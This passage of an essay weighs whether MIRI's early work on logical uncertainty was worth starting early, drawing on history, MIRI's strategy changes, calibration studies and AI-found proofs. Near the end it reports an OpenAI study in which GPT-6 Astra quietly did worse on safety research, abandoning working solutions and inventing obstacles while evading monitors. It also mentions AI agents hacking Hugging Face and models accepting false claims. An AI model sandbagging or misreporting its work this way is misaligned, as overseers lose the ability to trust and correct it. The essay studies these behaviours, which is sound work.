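- The prediction is complicated.
- The solution is useful for little else.
- People get little feedback on whether they are succeeding.
- They start fifteen or more years ahead.

The conference shared some of these features but lacked the last. David Baltimore, one of its organizers, told Grace that the scientists spent little time on dangers more than five years away, and that he knew of nobody who had predicted the new methods. Herbert Boyer described those methods at a meeting in 1973. By July 1974 scientists had called for a pause in the riskiest experiments, which everyone observed, and they wrote their rules seven months later. If anything, this is a precedent for acting quickly once a danger appears. But the biologists needed gloves, sealed rooms and weakened bacteria, which are much easier to produce at short notice than new mathematics.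 The danger also turned out to be almost nonexistent, so nobody found out whether the rules would have prevented a disaster.

### What a handful of cases can show

None of these cases is a clear example of people working out a theory decades ahead for a specific danger and having it ready only because they started early. Successes could be rare because such efforts usually fail or, as AI Impacts pointed out, because few people have tried. The four examples on its list are all about nuclear weapons, and three are about Szilárd, so they are closer to one case than to four. Even if there had been three independent attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 50 percent.

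A list with many successes would be no easier to interpret. A commenter on Sinick's project warned that people remember many of these cases because of their foresight or impact, which makes the proportion of successes "almost meaningless". Suppose that 1,000 groups prepare for distant problems and 20 succeed. If historians remember half of the successes but only 1 percent of the failures, they will know of 10 successes and about 10 failures, so the success rate will appear to be about 50 percent although it is actually 2 percent.

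Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong, and said he was not simply counting successes and failures. This is a fair reply, because a single case can show how an early effort fails even if it can't show how often. Tsiolkovsky's readers ignored him, Arrhenius misjudged the consequences, and Szilárd's campaign depended on people he could not control. None of these efforts failed because the science took too long, which is the danger an early start on logical uncertainty was supposed to avert. Larger collections of cases have not settled the matter. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past forecasting exercises with predictions at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much of value from them.

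### Speeding up AI

An early theory could also bring the deadline closer, as Wei Dai feared. Soares and Fallenstein chose topics partly to avoid this danger. They feared that people might learn enough about intelligence to build a system that rapidly improves itself before they learned enough to make it reliable. Rival teams would then have reasons to cut corners. The agenda was therefore supposed to cover only tools specific to building aligned systems.

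Logical uncertainty fits this criterion poorly, as Soares and Fallenstein partly concede in both versions of their agenda. They replied that the theory would help safety more, but they became more cautious about how much. They first wrote that progress would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design, and later changed this to "markedly easier".

The formula can include this loss. Suppose that when a finished theory helps, it turns a disaster into a good outcome, so the gain of 0.02 is a gain in the chance of a good outcome. Suppose also that a finished theory brings advanced AI forward by one year, and that each lost year of other safety research lowers that chance by 2 percentage points. Starting early raises the chance of a finished theory by 0.2, so the lost research lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, a fifth of the gain. If the theory brought AI forward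 by five years, the loss would be 0.02 and would cancel the gain.

Five years seems too high for anything resembling logical induction, whose algorithm is far too slow to run. But a theory too abstract to help people build AI faster may also be too abstract to help them build it safely, so defenders of the agenda have to explain why it would help more with safety than with speed. Soares and Fallenstein again answered that builders without a theory have only intuition to judge their shortcuts by. This matters more for safety than for performance, because a team can try a shortcut and keep it if the system performs better, but cannot test for a catastrophe in the same way. A team trying to avoid one therefore has more use for an explanation of when the shortcut will fail. The reply is plausible, but it assumes that the theory will provide such explanations for real systems.

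Researchers could try to limit the downside by sharing their results only with people who care about safety. Szilárd's campaign shows how easily such an arrangement can fail. It needed every physicist with a sensitive result to withhold it, and it largely ended when one of them decided to publish.

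## What do the years since 2015 show?

Historical cases could not settle whether starting early on logical uncertainty would help, but more than a decade has passed since Soares and Fallenstein called for an early start. They expected researchers to make progress immediately. They also warned that capable systems might arrive before the theory, and that people could not safely leave those systems to develop it.

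### How MIRI's program ended

Within two years of the agenda, MIRI had logical induction, which is still the main result. But in 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a new project, which its *2018 Update* (2018) describes. Programmers would build software to test the researchers' ideas, and MIRI hoped to find a new basis for optimization (a computer's search for good solutions) that people could understand from the start. It would be an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments to their weights. MIRI kept the technical details private. Work on the 2014 agenda, by then usually called agent foundations, continued alongside the new project.

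MIRI gave a practical reason for the change. It had money for more researchers, but only a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician" could speed up the older work, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could help with the new project. This is some evidence that a field that starts late would have trouble catching up, since one that couldn't absorb more people in 2018 may not be able to absorb them quickly later. The evidence is weak because MIRI had also required its hires to share its research taste very closely.

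MIRI said that logical induction offered "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, and an interesting hint about how AI systems might reason, but that it did not fully explain how probabilistic reasoning about mathematical facts works.

By the end of 2020 the new project had "largely failed", as Soares put it in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares could not say whether they had carried it out badly, chosen too hard a subject or started from a flawed theory. They gave it up partly because the work was going too slowly for the time he thought was left.

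Soares was writing about the project that began in 2017, not about logical uncertainty in general. Agent foundations research continued, and the same post lists some of its results, including a journal version of Kosoy's work on optimal estimators and Demski's essay on the change of perspective behind logical induction. Lack of money was not the problem either. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million that year and received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, almost nine times the grant that followed the unenthusiastic reviews of 2016.

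MIRI made a larger change in 2023, when it put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI (2024) explained the change in a strategy update the following January. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and they had found politicians and the public more willing to listen than expected. In a poll in the fall of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers gave a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks, and the median answer was nine years away.

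In June 2024 MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had first considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as a separately funded group under MIRI's legal sponsorship. In August, Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) reported that he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet found funding. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years, so it had not dropped the research for lack of money.

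These decisions are evidence more about the deadline than about the mathematics. MIRI's leaders had come to think that advanced AI would be built before the theory was ready. MIRI did not report that the problem was insoluble or that the theory would be useless. The questions in the 2014 agenda were chosen to matter however long advanced AI took, but the answers still had to arrive in time, and Cotton-Barratt's analysis had already implied that a general theory would be a poor bet if the deadline came early.

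Some people thought MIRI was giving up too soon. One commenter on the strategy update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried to develop original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence of what others might find. The commenter gave the example of late nineteenth-century physics, when researchers looked for the ether for decades before Einstein showed that they did not need it. This is a reasonable defense of continuing the research, but it implies that nobody can predict when the necessary idea will come, which is a problem for a plan that depends on having it by a certain date.

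The work continues on a small scale. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), Demski had grants and donations to cover his research in 2025 and 2026 and was looking for money for 2027. He had mentored four people and published a sequel to *Understanding Trust*, in which any action, not just deliberate self-modification, may disrupt the agent's own computation. He now placed most of his hope in a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, who had earlier found the prior that resists trolls.

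Logical induction was one of six topics at a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, planned for about 35 people, according to Iliad's announcement. Iliad also runs a yearly meeting of more than 100 people on mathematical approaches to alignment, with agent foundations as one of many subjects. Carnegie Mellon also has a laboratory for decision theory and game theory, which the Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 for 2021 to 2025, but the laboratory's subject is cooperation between AI systems. ARC's work on heuristic estimators is better funded than most of these efforts, as its contest shows, but ARC is not trying to finish the theory MIRI wanted.

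### Capable systems without the theory

Soares and Fallenstein had allowed that rules of thumb might be enough to produce a superhuman system. In 2018 MIRI made the stronger claim that people did not need coherent concepts of optimization to reach AGI and could do it by trying things and keeping whatever worked. Its reason was that evolution had produced human intelligence without any model of what it was doing.

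This was right, at least for mathematics. A system looking for a long proof has to reason under logical uncertainty, because before it can prove anything it must guess which intermediate claims are true and which approaches are worth more time. The language models of 2026 do this well enough to help prove the Riemann hypothesis. They learned it from training on text and on problems with checkable answers, and no engineer gave them a logical prior or a market of traders. So a system can be very good at reasoning under logical uncertainty even though nobody has a satisfactory theory of it.

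It is harder to tell whether such a system's confidence in its guesses matches how often they are right. One way to find out is to ask it for a probability with each answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of about 2,500 very difficult questions, roughly two-fifths of them mathematical. OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, answered fewer than one in ten correctly, and its stated confidence typically differed from its actual success rate by more than 80 percentage points.

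The result is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it appears, because the exam's makers chose questions that leading models got wrong. A model that gives 90 percent confidence to every answer and is right nine times out of ten is perfectly calibrated, but an exam made up only of its mistakes would show a 90-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The exam does show that these models could not recognize unusually hard questions, which are where an agent most needs to know that it is guessing.

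*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested something closer to a mathematician's judgment. The researchers altered problems from 2025 competitions so that the statements to be proved were false, had experts refine the altered problems, and then asked models for proofs. The best model, GPT-5, went along with the false statement 29 percent of the time, as graded by another language model. A model may accept a false claim because it can't see the error or because it tends to agree with whoever is asking. The experiment doesn't separate these two failings, though either would mislead someone who relies on the proof.

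Part of the explanation lies in how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a confident guess never costs anything. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the model state a probability q with each answer and changed the reward to

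c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, and it then equals p². A model that is right 60 percent of the time has an expected reward of 0.36 if it states 60 percent confidence, and only 0.20 if it claims to be certain. Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. On a group of mathematical datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.26 with the usual reward and 0.10 with the new one, and accuracy did not fall.

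This improvement did not come from a theory of logical uncertainty. The penalty is the Brier score, which a meteorologist introduced in 1950 to grade weather forecasts. It works for mathematical claims as well as for weather because in both cases someone eventually learns the answer. That supports Dewey's suspicion that builders could get much of what they need from ordinary methods and training data.

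The models in these three studies are far behind those of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. More recent tests suggest that the underlying problem has not automatically gone away as models have improved. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Its report *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, which the firm published a month earlier, gave a figure of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The questions are about facts, not deductions, so this evidence is indirect. But the gap between these two leading models probably comes more from how they were trained to handle ignorance than from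 how much they know.

None of these numbers comes with a guarantee, and a model that is calibrated on competition problems may be badly overconfident about kinds of questions its developers never tested. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory largely for such cases, but logical induction would not settle them, because it does not establish when a reasoner's probabilities become reliable. The model's confidence hardly matters if a proof checker can examine the finished work. But some judgments can't be checked, such as an agent's decision about whether a plan is safe enough to start, and for those people have little to rely on besides a record of past performance.

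The agenda also predicted that systems built from poorly understood rules of thumb were unlikely to be aligned with human interests. The failures of 2026 give this some support, but they don't suggest that logical uncertainty in particular was the cause. In July, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Levine notes that another AI agent, not a person, gave them their goal. Better probabilities for unproved claims would not have changed that goal, and might have made the agents better at hacking.

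### Can people leave the theory to machines?

If AI systems can prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps they can also finish the theory of logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein expected people to hand over much of the research on safer systems to early smarter-than-human systems, if people could trust the results. They did not object to leaving computer vision to a machine, for example. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to want better vision, and a capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor at first. At the other extreme, if an agent has a reason to deceive its programmers, nobody should ask it to design a system that has no such reason.

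Their worry about logical uncertainty was instead that it is risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. They gave the example of Bayesian reasoning. Since people know how an ideal Bayesian revises its beliefs, they might ask a highly intelligent system to find better and better approximations to that ideal. Without probability theory, people could ask only for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would have no clear idea of what they were asking for.

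The theory helps people recognize a wrong method, as a medical test illustrates. Suppose that 1 person in 100 has a disease, and that a positive result is nine times as likely for people who have it as for people who don't. After a positive result, the odds of disease are 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8 percent. If a machine proposes a fast method that gives 50 percent, anyone who knows the rule can see that the method is wrong, but someone who doesn't might find 50 percent sensible and accept it.

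In the first version of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein considered a way around this. People could build a system that makes good enough decisions, confine it to areas where they trust it, and let it develop a better theory, perhaps by working out how its builders would have wanted it to decide. They thought people did not know enough even for this indirect approach. But people could do without a finished theory, in their view, if they understood the obstacles well enough to justify high confidence that the system would do its job correctly.

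A result from the fall of 2026 provides a harder test of this argument than was available in 2015. Computer scientists had long assumed that certain simple problems could not be solved much faster than by known methods, and used those assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too. One of these problems, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The known methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and most experts thought that no method could lower the exponent. An internal model at Anthropic found a proof that one can. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which lowers the exponent to 1.9992. The paper also lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

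The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent would save less than 2 percent of the steps even if each step took no longer than before. But the theoretical question was whether the exponent could fall at all, and an AI system showed that it could, contrary to what the field expected.

A second result concerns the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. Its proof runs to about 15,000 pages, too many for one person to verify easily. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) announced a version that a computer has checked. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, produced it in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

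In both cases, as with the Riemann hypothesis, people had stated the question long before any machine answered it. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a particular sentence, but not that the sentence captures what people wanted to know. Levine treats defining the desired behavior as a separate stage in building any AI system, before measuring, training and testing. One of his examples is a tool that finds a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The checker accepts the proof, and only a person who reads the statement carefully will notice that it is too weak.

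The theory of logical uncertainty consists largely of such choices. A machine could translate the main theorem about logical inductors into Lean, and the checker could confirm that the algorithm meets the criterion. The checker would also accept an algorithm that meets the criterion but gives useless probabilities today. Whether that matters depends on whether anyone has to make a decision today, which the theorem does not cover.

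Despite this distinction, machines may still be able to find good definitions. Mathematicians usually need new concepts to prove a hard theorem, and a concept that makes the proof possible has passed a real test. An AI system could also propose criteria for good reasoning and prove what follows from each. Garrabrant and colleagues judged their own criterion in much this way, against a list of properties that people had wanted. A machine might quickly find a criterion that keeps most of the properties they obtained and adds a limit on how long prices can stay bad. But some desired properties conflict, so somebody has to decide which to give up. A machine can find these conflicts and explain the consequences of dropping either property, but people would need a reason to trust its judgment about what they need before letting it choose.

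They would also need to know that it was trying. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when they were described as safety research and about 16 percent when they were described as capabilities research, a difference of about three-eighths. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

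OpenAI found that the drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts. It said that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the exact cause is unknown. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behavior.

The same thing may not happen with logical uncertainty. Proving theorems about prices for arithmetical sentences raises few ethical doubts, and a researcher could present most of the work as ordinary mathematics. A model also can't fake a proof that Lean will accept, but it can fail to find one, and the researcher would have trouble telling whether the model made too little effort or the problem was hard. Low effort is even harder to detect when the task is to find a definition, because a model that stops at a mediocre criterion still produces something that looks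 like finished work.

Much in this record supports the view that the theory can wait. Proofs that once took a few unusual mathematicians months or years may now take a group of AI agents days, so researchers who start late have a much better chance of catching up. In the earlier formula, q₂ has moved toward q₁, which leaves little to gain from starting early. On this reading, people in 2015 underestimated how much of the work machines would do.

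Defenders of an early start can reply that machines have been fastest where people had already chosen a precise question. Much of the progress on logical uncertainty in 2015 and 2016 consisted of finding such questions, including the Benford test. If nobody continues this work, there may be no good question to give the machines when they are able to work on it. One commenter on MIRI's announcement had drafted an open letter against dropping the agent foundations team, wanting such research to be ready for "a possible AI assisted research window". After talking with the team, the commenter decided that the team would be better off in an organization that believed in its work, and began helping its members look for one.

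Both sides can accept that machines now do much of the proving. They disagree about whether people can also let machines choose the criterion for good reasoning under a deadline, and there is less evidence on that. The theorems of 2026 provide little, since none of them required a machine to make that choice. OpenAI's experiment provides only indirect evidence, because it used coding tasks, but it gives reason to expect that people who delegate the choice will need some way to judge the answer themselves.
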